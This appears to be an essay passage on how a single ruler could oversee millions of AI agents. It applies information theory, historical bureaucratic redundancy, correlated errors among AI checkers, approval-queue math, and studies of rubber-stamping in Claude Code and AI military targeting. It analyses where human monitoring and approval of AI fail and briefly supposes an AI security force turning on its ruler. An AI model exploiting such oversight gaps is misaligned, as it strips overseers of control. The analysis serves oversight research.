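Neuroscientists have since estimated one person's capacity. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, hits ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Rates ranged from about 5 bits a second for memorising digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

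These figures count only what affects the result of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, but he accepted it for conscious tasks. Governing is mostly conscious, so the estimate is reasonable for a ruler.

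Over a working year of 3,125 hours, 10 bits a second comes to about 112 million bits, or 14 megabytes. Rates of 5 to 50 bits a second give 56 million to 560 million bits. At 10 bits a second, a ruler with a million AI agents would have about 112 bits a year for each, enough for one sentence of English. With a billion agents, he could give one yes-or-no answer a year for every nine of them.

Most rulers use far less than their capacity. A person can handle about 6,000 bits in ten minutes, but a ruler who spends ten minutes on a proposal and then approves or rejects it contributes at most one bit to the result. If he did this 18,750 times a year, he would contribute at most 18,750 bits. Whoever drafted the proposals would supply the rest of the information in the decisions, as agencies did when they sent the Politburo its draft decisions.

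A country can easily produce more variety than one person can handle. If each of 100,000 villages could be in any of 1,024 conditions on a given day, describing them all would take 365 million bits a year. A larger army would do little to help a ruler who can't take in that much information. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies Ashby's ideas to AI agents, points out that when the information channel is the bottleneck, the problem isn't the controller's strategy or a lack of power to act.

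But villages are not independent. Suppose twenty provinces can each have a good or a bad harvest. That makes more than a million combinations, or 20 bits. If a drought either ruins every harvest or spares them all, there are only two combinations, or one bit. Ashby called such patterns constraints, and thought that finding them was often the only hope for a regulator with fixed capacity. AI could help a ruler a great deal by finding the few causes behind many local troubles.

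### Simplifying what the ruler governs

Rulers have usually coped by treating the country as simpler than it is. In the early 1930s, the Soviet planning agency Gosplan drew up balances that compared the expected supply of a good with its uses. According to Gregory and Harrison, the most comprehensive covered only 30 raw materials, 8 energy sources and 4 types of machinery. Gosplan divided these among four users: large-scale industry, small-scale industry, food processing and exports. That makes at most 168 allocations for the Soviet economy.

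The short list doesn't show how much planners could have handled. Gosplan's methods were still primitive, and Stalin had purged its specialists and told the agency he did not want balances that restricted him. Gosplan also avoided detailed work that others might blame it for, and refused to take responsibility for specifying orders by product or customer.

Pipes and rails are not interchangeable to a factory that needs pipes, even if a planner counts both as steel. Factories dealt with many such problems through unauthorised trades, including one that involved "an ordinary suitcase full of cigarettes". Gregory and Harrison found that planning mistakes were so frequent that factories could not have carried out their orders without such deals. The plan had left out most of the economy's variety, and people further down had to respond to it themselves.

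The political scientist James Scott described many similar cases in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. Governments gave people permanent surnames, standardised weights and measures, and mapped who owned which field, so that officials in the capital could understand and tax places they had never visited. Scott called this making a society legible.

Some governments simplified what they managed as well as their records of it. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which made the timber easy to count and cut. The first crop grew well, but later ones did worse, partly because they lacked the undergrowth and wildlife that had helped keep the old forest's soil fertile. In Ashby's formula, the foresters reduced the variety they had to manage, but they also reduced K, the protection that the forest provided without anyone managing it.

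AI agents could keep separate balances for millions of goods, so a ruler would have less reason to simplify the economy, though he would still have to simplify the information he reviewed himself.

### Amplifying the ruler

A ruler can also try to increase his own variety. Ashby compared this to using a crane, which lifts with power from coal or oil rather than from the operator's hand. The basic type of amplifier, he wrote, is a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father is willing to lift them for him.

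Regulation works in the same way. Suppose a water bath needs its temperature raised or lowered 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between two options, or one bit, so a year's corrections take 36,500 bits. If the owner can build a thermostat through choices totalling 1,000 bits, he gets about 36 times as much regulation in that year as he put in. The thermostat gets the additional information from its surroundings by sensing the temperature directly, so the owner never has to know it.

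The British management consultant Stafford Beer tried to do something similar for the Chilean economy. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an online notebook, lists Beer among the people Ashby influenced. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government invited Beer to help it run the industries it was nationalising. His project, Cybersyn, connected factories to the capital by telex. Software compared their production figures with forecasts and flagged unusual changes. The warning went first to the factory, and to the next level up only if the factory had not fixed the problem in time.

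Beer's design filtered out most of the variety before it reached the top and left most of the responses to the factories. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and redirect the trucks still running. The network was clearly useful, but this is weak evidence that it amplified the president's capacity to respond, since much of the benefit came from officials communicating with one another. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could test the whole system for long.

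### Whose variety it is

Ashby ended his book by asking whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. Capable AI agents would come much closer to such a regulator than Cybersyn did. The person in charge might have to say very little. Zheng and Meister give the small example of a paralysed patient who could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words if it predicted what she was likely to want.

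Ashby's theory supports the hope that a ruler could do the same with a country. He distinguished the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which deals with disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller gets whatever outcome he chooses and has to send only that choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a ruler could control a country far more complex than he could understand.

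A short order leaves many choices open. Suppose a ruler tells his AI staff to keep bread affordable. They could subsidise bakers, import wheat, hold down the price farmers receive, or ration flour. If 1,000 different policies would satisfy the order, choosing one takes about ten bits of information, which the AI supplies from its training and its data. The ruler can supply those bits himself only by giving a more detailed order, which uses up his own capacity.

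One way to tell who is governing is to imagine replacing either the ruler or the AI. If replacing the ruler would barely change the policies but replacing the AI would change them a lot, then most of the choices come from the AI or whoever trained it, even if the ruler is happy with all the results. If the reverse is true, the AI is amplifying the ruler.

Suppose a government makes a billion independent yes-or-no decisions a year. At 10 bits a second, the ruler could determine at most 11% of them. But real decisions are not independent, so one ruling can settle many of them. When the AI draws on the ruler's past rulings, it uses variety that came from him, but it has to supply its own in cases those rulings don't cover.

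A very good regulator also makes it harder for the ruler to know what to ask for. Ashby observed that passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell from the flight whether it is windy. If an AI staff dealt smoothly with every shortage, the ruler would learn little about shortages from the results. Chin and colleagues think being in control requires the ability to keep resetting goals, and a ruler who doesn't know what problems his staff is handling has little basis for resetting them.

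### Applying a theorem about regulators to politics

A ruler who cares about only a few outcomes may need very little variety. If the dam keeper only has to keep the water at or below 12 feet, he can lower it by two feet every time without looking at the river, because that one response deals with every disturbance. The fencer also has only one aim, to stay alive, but he needs many different parries. So the variety a ruler with few aims needs depends on how many different things could defeat those aims.

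Critics disagree about how much the law explains. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls it a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth about the world may miss other ways to control something. Ashby said that the law owed nothing to experiment because it is about the possible arrangements of entries in a table. Experiments can show only whether a real situation fits the table.

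Whether one ruler can match the complexity of a country is very hard to establish. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, describes attempts to apply the law to institutions and nations as "more art than science". The estimate of a ruler's capacity at least comes from measurements, but nobody has a comparable figure for a country, because the number of states it can be in depends on which differences one counts. For example, a tax collector might put two villages in the same category while a doctor puts them in different ones.

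Ashby also assumed that someone had already decided which outcomes were acceptable. In politics, people often disagree about that, as the two officials in Milwaukee did over the playgrounds.

Finally, rebels, smugglers and foreign governments, unlike a river behind a dam, can watch how a ruler responds and look for a move he has no answer to. Ashby recognised that such struggles belong to game theory, in which each side's moves depend on the other's. An AI staff could invent new responses much faster than the ruler could, but opponents with AI agents could also invent new disturbances faster.

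## Competing agencies as a check on what the ruler is told

A ruler who doubts a governor's report of a good harvest can't inspect every field, but he can ask a second official about the harvest. If the two accounts differ, at least one is wrong. If both officials know he will compare their accounts, each has more reason to be accurate.

A second account helps a ruler check the first only if its author has different motives or makes different mistakes. AI could give a ruler as many extra accounts as he liked at little cost, but those accounts might be wrong in the same places as the first.

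### Gosplan as Stalin's truth-teller

Stalin judged most of the officials around him by their results, so he did not trust them to report those results truthfully. Gregory and Harrison argue that he kept the planning agency Gosplan for this reason. Gosplan only had to report honestly whether the economy had succeeded, while ministers had to make it succeed. If Gosplan had run factories, it would have had failures of its own to hide. It employed about 900 specialists in the early 1930s, and Stalin did not want it to have a large staff or great powers.

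Sergo Ordzhonikidze's career shows how much this separation mattered. He led the fight against "disloyal" managers as head of the party's control commission, but ardently defended them once he became minister of heavy industry.

Stalin relied on other agencies besides Gosplan and gave them overlapping duties. One was the economic administration of the NKVD, the security police. The party control commission, which Markevich's *The Dictator's Dilemma* calls one of Stalin's key monitoring organizations, also investigated cases where officials had failed to carry out orders.

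But Gosplan got much of its information from the ministries it was supposed to check. They held back data, sometimes on grounds of national security, and submitted their plans at the last minute. They often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories. In April 1933 Gosplan complained that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use. An honest agency given false figures will unknowingly pass them on, and a second agency that uses the same figures will confirm them.

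Gosplan's staff also had to protect themselves. During the purge that began in 1929, one planning official remarked that specialists were admitting in the corridors that they would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones. Freeing an agency from responsibility for output removes one reason to lie, but its staff may still fear the ruler.

Even when Stalin received an accurate report that an order had failed, he could not tell from it why. The official might have shirked, or the order might have been impossible, for example because it allotted too little steel. In Markevich's model, only the official knows which it was. If the order is important enough, the dictator punishes the official and sends extra resources, which gets the job done whatever the cause. For less important orders, doing both isn't worthwhile. In the simplest version of the model, he then punishes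 some officials and abandons other orders, including some that the official could have carried out.

Loyal AI agents would make failures easier to interpret. If a ruler could be sure that his agents were able to do a job and had honestly tried, he would know to look for the mistake in his order.

### Overlapping offices in Nazi Germany

Adolf Hitler's government had even more overlapping agencies. The foreign ministry competed with a bureau run by Joachim von Ribbentrop and a party office under Alfred Rosenberg. From 1936 Hermann Göring's Four Year Plan organization competed with the economics ministry. The armed forces and the SS each had an intelligence service. Historians disagree about whether Hitler set his subordinates against each other deliberately or let the confusion grow because he disliked routine administration.

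Many officials were eager to report a rival's failures to Hitler. But the cabinet did not meet after February 1938, so ministers had no regular occasion to challenge one another's accounts in front of him. They competed for his favour, often by guessing what he wanted and offering more of it. Two rivals who both want to please the ruler may tell him the same comforting story, so competition alone doesn't produce accurate reports.

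### Divided security forces

Many dictators divide their armed forces and secret police, mostly because they fear a coup. Greitens's *Dictators and their Secret Police* argues that this division makes dictators less able to deal with popular unrest. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had several intelligence agencies and several military forces, with no authority to coordinate them. East Germany gave secret police work to one ministry, the Stasi. Greitens argues that divided forces gather worse intelligence about the population and have incentives to escalate violence. A single force can identify opponents earlier, so it relies more on surveillance and less on killing.

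Dividing the work among rival agencies can leave a ruler knowing less. He learns from comparing two reports only if they cover the same events and both reach him. The agencies have reason to keep their discoveries to themselves, and each may have only part of the evidence of a plot.

It is hard to tell how much of the damage the division itself causes. The divided forces Greitens describes also tend to recruit from a narrow social group, which would make it harder for them to learn what people outside that group think. AI agents belong to no such group, so this part of the problem might not apply to them.

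Her cases may also be unusual. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book, Joseph Wright objects that almost all her cases are dictatorships that later became democracies peacefully. Risa Brooks doubts that rulers have to divide their forces to prevent coups. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt avoided a coup for three decades by striking a bargain with the military, and some communist governments in Eastern Europe had party officials monitor a centralized force.

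Dividing the forces gives only partial protection against coups. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied "counterbalancing", in which a ruler uses other armed forces, such as a presidential guard, as a counterweight to the army. She found that it made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less common, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Her 2020 book uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that the added risk came from new militias and intelligence services, while presidential guards and militarized police had no significant effect. De Bruin could not rule out that rulers created new forces because they already expected a coup.

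De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts and found that a counterbalancing force mattered mainly because its members had reason to resist, since they stood to lose their positions if the plotters won. AI agents with no interest in their own positions would not have this reason to resist, though they also would not resent a new rival. If an AI security force turned against the ruler, a second force would protect him only if it had not been affected by whatever went wrong in the first.

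### Landau's case for duplication

The classic defence of overlapping agencies is more about mistakes than plots. Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with a flight on which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem and landed safely. Landau argued that airliners are reliable because they are full of such duplication, while reformers tend to treat duplication in government as waste. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect an error.

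A little duplication can also make a system much more reliable. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *can defense acquisition become highly reliable yes just add redundancy* (2022), says that reliability grows geometrically while the number of extra parts grows arithmetically. Farnam Street gives an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred.

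A second checker helps less when both checkers miss false reports for the same reason. Suppose officials send a ruler 10,000 false reports, and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, about 1%, or 100 reports, get past both. Now suppose half of each checker's misses share a cause, such as a forged ledger that both trust. Both then miss the same 500 reports. Each also misses 500 of the other 9,500, and if those misses are independent, about 26 of those reports get past both. In total, both checkers miss about 526 reports, or about 5%.

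| Checkers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 501 |
| 10 | practically none | 500 |

When checkers can all fail from a shared cause, a second checker helps a good deal, but any more add almost nothing. Machines have the same problem. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA report, states that no amount of redundancy can reduce the total failure rate below the rate of failures from a common cause.

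Agencies also differ from brake circuits in that they can choose how hard to work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier models for taking agencies' behaviour as given. Two inspectors who each know the other will check the accounts may both check less carefully.

### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

AI models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

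Buying from rival developers would help only slightly. In the smaller set, after allowing for accuracy, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company than if they came from different ones. In the larger set, the difference was about seven points. Accuracy mattered more. In the smaller set, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors over 13 points more often than two average models.

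These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to AI. The answer key may also contain mistakes. If two good models both gave the right answer to a question with a mistaken key, Kim and colleagues would count it as a shared error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. It compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival developers, on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

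The models may be less alike than this suggests, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 20% chance will both have a large error if it happens. The human figures also come from earlier research, so the questions may have been harder or easier to predict. And GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones could differ.

Correlations like these would greatly reduce the value of a second checker. If each checker misses a share p of false reports, and their misses have a correlation of r, then

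share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10% and r is 0.2, in the middle of the human range, two checkers together miss 2.8%. If r is 0.77, the average for the three models, they miss 7.9%, little better than one checker alone. These figures are only an illustration, because errors in forecasting may not correlate the same way as errors in checking reports.

Shared errors also affect how AI models judge each other. Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, treating its own as correct. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models from the judge's own company often gained the most. The judge underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. If a ruler used such a model to compare two governors' AI staffs, the staff running on the judge's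 own family of models could seem better than it was.

If the agencies' AIs judge warnings similarly, every agency could also hold back the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with an expected 0.3% if the employers had ranked them independently and at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. But a ruler with 20 agencies might similarly miss many warnings if each agency passed on only those its AI thought most important.

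A better model can make up for a lack of independence. Two identical checkers that each miss 1% of false reports will together miss 1%, the same as two independent checkers that each miss 10%. A ruler might reasonably use the best available model for everything, though he would then have no independent check on its mistakes.

Giving checkers different evidence would probably add more variety than giving them different names or employers. One agent could read the governor's report on the harvest while another estimated its size from satellite images. This fits Ao and colleagues' proof that extra agents beat an ideal decider only by bringing in new information.

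A human inspector could also be useful despite being worse at the job than AI. In the example where two checkers together miss 5.3% of false reports, adding a person who misses 40%, independently of the other two, would cut the share that all three miss to 2.1%. A ruler who replaced all his inspectors with AI would lose that benefit.

### What disagreement costs the ruler

Independent checkers are useful because they disagree when one of them is wrong, but someone then has to settle the disagreement. Suppose a ruler receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 1,000 are false. Two checkers review every report, and each misses 10% of the false ones and wrongly objects to 2% of the true ones. The table shows what happens if the ruler spends ten minutes on each report they disagree about. In the second row, half of each checker's misses and half of its mistaken objections share a cause with the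 other checker's.

| Checkers' mistakes | False reports both miss | Disagreements | Ruler's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 533 | 89 |
| Half share a cause | 53 | 273 | 45 |

Disagreements between independent checkers would take up about a tenth of the 875 hours a year that the average chief executive in Porter and Nohria's study spent outside meetings. The ruler could easily conclude that the less independent pair was better, because they would take up half as much of his time and seem to work together better, but they would miss five times as many false reports.

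Stalin wanted to hear about disagreements, but he also complained that Gosplan's specialists were turning the Politburo into "a court of appeals or a council of elders". Gregory and Harrison think the Politburo's need for a tie-breaker helps explain his rise to sole power. A ruler may therefore gain authority by settling his subordinates' disputes, if he has time for them.

AI checkers could settle most disputes by voting. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of false reports would miss only 2.8% by majority vote, without taking up any of the ruler's time. If he instead looked into every report that even one of them doubted, they would miss only 0.1%, but this would take him hours. Voting would also fail if two of the checkers shared a blind spot, because they would outvote the third even when it had noticed the problem.

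A ruler could also reduce disputes by duplicating less. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) discusses how a civilian government could keep control of the computers that run its AI, and compares dividing power over these systems with counterbalancing an army. It suggests keeping ordinary operations integrated but giving independent, simple components the narrow powers to verify what a system has done, revoke its permissions and restore control. It argues that dividing power this way helps only if no single group can disable every route to recovery. For example, five inspection systems that all depend on one supplier might fail together.

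Sahoo and Shenk argue by analogy and did not test their argument on real systems. It still offers a way around part of the problem Greitens describes, because agents could share intelligence while a separate body kept the power to stop them. The argument also resembles Stalin's reason for keeping Gosplan small and out of production. But simple components can't judge policy. If two capable AI advisers disagreed about whether a governor was right to pardon the rebels, the ruler would have to study the case himself or choose which adviser to believe.

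## One human approver and operations at machine speed

A ruler who can't tell which adviser to believe can still forbid anyone to act without his approval. Proposed actions then wait in a queue for him. Mao's 1953 rule about central documents created such a queue. It was usually short, but AI agents could send a ruler thousands of requests an hour.

### Approval as a queue

In the simplest model, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one approver deals with them in order at an average rate μ. The time each request takes also varies at random. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from asking to getting an answer is

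mean time to clearance = 1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose a ruler can handle 60 requests an hour.

| Requests an hour | Average time to clearance | Average number outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 54 | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 59 |
| 60 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 54 to 59 requests an hour adds less than a tenth to the ruler's work but makes everyone wait six times as long. He has spare minutes at either rate, but he can't save them for the next rush. To answer within two minutes on average, he has to be idle half the time. The fan-out formula ignores waiting, so a ruler who followed it would use that idle time to direct more agents.

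Requests also accumulate while the ruler sleeps. If agents send 54 an hour around the clock, 432 arrive in eight hours. He reduces that backlog by only 96 in the sixteen hours he is awake, so it grows every day. He can keep up only if requests average fewer than 40 an hour. Real requests would probably also come in bursts, because one crisis affects many agents at once, and bursts make the waits longer than the formula predicts.

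If a thousand agents each send one request an hour, the ruler has 3.6 seconds for each request. He can always keep up by reading less. At 54 requests an hour, cutting his reading time from a minute to 30 seconds cuts the average wait from ten minutes to less than one. His staff would notice the shorter queue at once but might not notice the worse decisions for months.

### How approval decays under load

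The best evidence on how people approve AI agents' actions comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user's permission for every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That may be reasonable, since most of the requests were probably harmless. To find out whether people were reading them, Anthropic had a research firm give coding work to 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

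Anthropic was promoting its auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of these requests. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition. Still, the danger in a ruler's worst decisions may be harder to spot than in these commands, which were obviously dangerous.

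Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, so both checks seem to have had trouble with some of the same kinds of commands. Using both would have let 110 commands through instead of 116.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in them, because rejecting a plan is often a matter of preference. Plans come up less often than commands, and users are more likely to have an opinion about a plan.

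An approver often gets advice along with the request, and may rely on it too much. Psychologists call this automation bias when the advice comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer.

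The main comparison used the easier cases in which people received AI advice and could check the answer themselves. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

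Training may therefore help, though the experiment can't establish this. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in ways other than training. Each person also judged only ten aircraft, too few to show the kind of decline that Anthropic saw after 50 requests. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that tests of military AI reveal little about how people use it under stress and time pressure.

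More reliable AI could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these mistakes when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A ruler whose agents had been right 10,000 times in a row would have little reason to read the next request closely.

Approvers can also err by refusing good advice. In both groups, people rejected a correct answer from the AI in about 45% of the trials, although some may have trusted their own eyes. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

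### Four ways to ask the ruler less often

A ruler can shorten the approval queue by authorizing whole classes of action in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this using the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner approves every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she only reviews overall patterns, she may learn too late that it has been sharing confidential information. So she sets rules and values beforehand, along with conditions under which it must consult her, and revises them after inspecting what it did.

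She gives up judging each case individually. She also has to write down much that a human secretary would pick up from colleagues, such as which correspondents need careful handling. People in a hurry tend to define the classes too broadly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules to allow certain commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

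Users also seem to give agents more freedom as they get used to them. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy. Their trust could be well founded, since they had seen more of its work, but a ruler would probably also grant broader standing permissions over time.

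The ruler could instead approve only actions above some threshold, such as those that cost more than a certain sum or might kill someone. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who does this with code. He runs three or four sessions at once without approving their actions, but reviews work that affects other teams. Anthropic likewise recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

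A ruler who spends a minute on each request can approve at most 960 in a sixteen-hour day. If his agents take a million actions a day, the threshold for requiring his approval has to exclude about 99.9% of them. Someone else must judge which actions exceed the threshold, and the ruler never sees those wrongly judged to fall below it. Small actions can also add up to a large one. If arresting one official falls below the threshold, his agents could purge the civil service through a thousand separate arrests that he never approved.

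Sampling doesn't delay actions, because the ruler reviews them afterwards. Suppose 100 of the million daily actions are harmful, and he reads 500 at random, which takes more than eight hours a day at a minute each. On average, he comes across a harmful action about once every 20 days, and his agents take about 2,000 harmful actions in that time. There is a 5% chance that he will go 60 days without coming across any.

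This assumes that he recognizes every harmful action he sees. If he notices only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, he will catch one about every five months. Sampling works much better for common faults. If 1% of actions go against his wishes, a sample of 500 will include about five.

Software could pick out suspicious actions for him to read. If it flagged 10,000 a day and 90 of the 100 harmful ones were among them, a random sample of 500 flagged actions would contain four or five harmful ones. To learn what the software misses, he would still need to draw part of his sample at random from all the actions. Reviewing actions after they happen also can't undo irreversible ones, such as a missile strike.

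A veto with a time limit stops the queue from growing, because any action goes ahead unless the ruler objects within, say, ten minutes. If a thousand requests arrive each hour and he spends a minute on each, he can read 6% of them. The other 94% go ahead because he said nothing, and while he sleeps, all of them do. If silence meant refusal, his government would stop almost entirely. Approval by default suits actions that he can easily reverse. Because he formally has a chance to stop every action, he might feel more in control than he is.

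### Human approval of military targets

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, placed heavy demands on human approval. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to mark possible targets and suggest how to strike them. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven had matched an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

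If one person had approved all of the first day's strikes without sleeping, they would have had 86 seconds for each. The US military instead divides the work among analysts who verify the intelligence, lawyers who review the target and commanders who make the final decision, according to Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle*. People also did some of the checking in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers would have looked again at a preselected target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A ruler could also reduce his own workload by adding approvers, but he would then be relying on other people's judgment again.

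On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg.

Defense One (2026) reports that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the note was in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

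Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. Defense One takes it as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target lists, and think AI could have noticed the new walls and separate entrance. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter that also relies on Bloomberg, reports that an internal review blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon still had not published its inquiry in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American forces had made similar mistakes before this war. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan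 that killed at least 42 people.

Whoever gave the final approval probably had a file that described a military site. Rereading the file would not have revealed the mistake, but even Iranian business listings included the school. A shorter queue therefore prevents this kind of mistake only if the approver uses the extra time to check the file against other sources.

In a raid, the approver may have nothing else to check. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 operation in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the American surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A human made the decision, but apparently based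 it on something only the software had noticed.

Since Minab, Central Command has strengthened its reviews of planned targets, and Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence. The Yeshiva World reports that commanders still make the final decision and that Maven can't correct the official databases by itself. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

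The rules that decide what needs approval, and from whom, may matter more than the final approval of each strike. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each target suggested by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Current and former U.S. security officials told Allam (2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*) that the Trump administration had broadened the categories of permitted targets and let lower-ranking people authorize lethal force. Changes like these shorten the wait for thousands of later strikes without requiring anyone to review them faster.

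### Fighting a faster rival

Armed forces want AI partly because it saves time. Military writers describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) sets out the argument that a force gains an advantage by completing this loop faster than its enemy. By the time the slower side acts, the situation it was responding to has changed. If a ruler must approve each strike, strikes queue for his approval and his side's loop slows down.

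The cost depends on how soon an opportunity disappears. Suppose enemy missile launchers stay in one place for an average of 30 minutes and leave at random times. They then leave at a rate δ of two an hour, and the share still there when the ruler approves a strike is

share still there = (μ − λ) / (μ − λ + δ)

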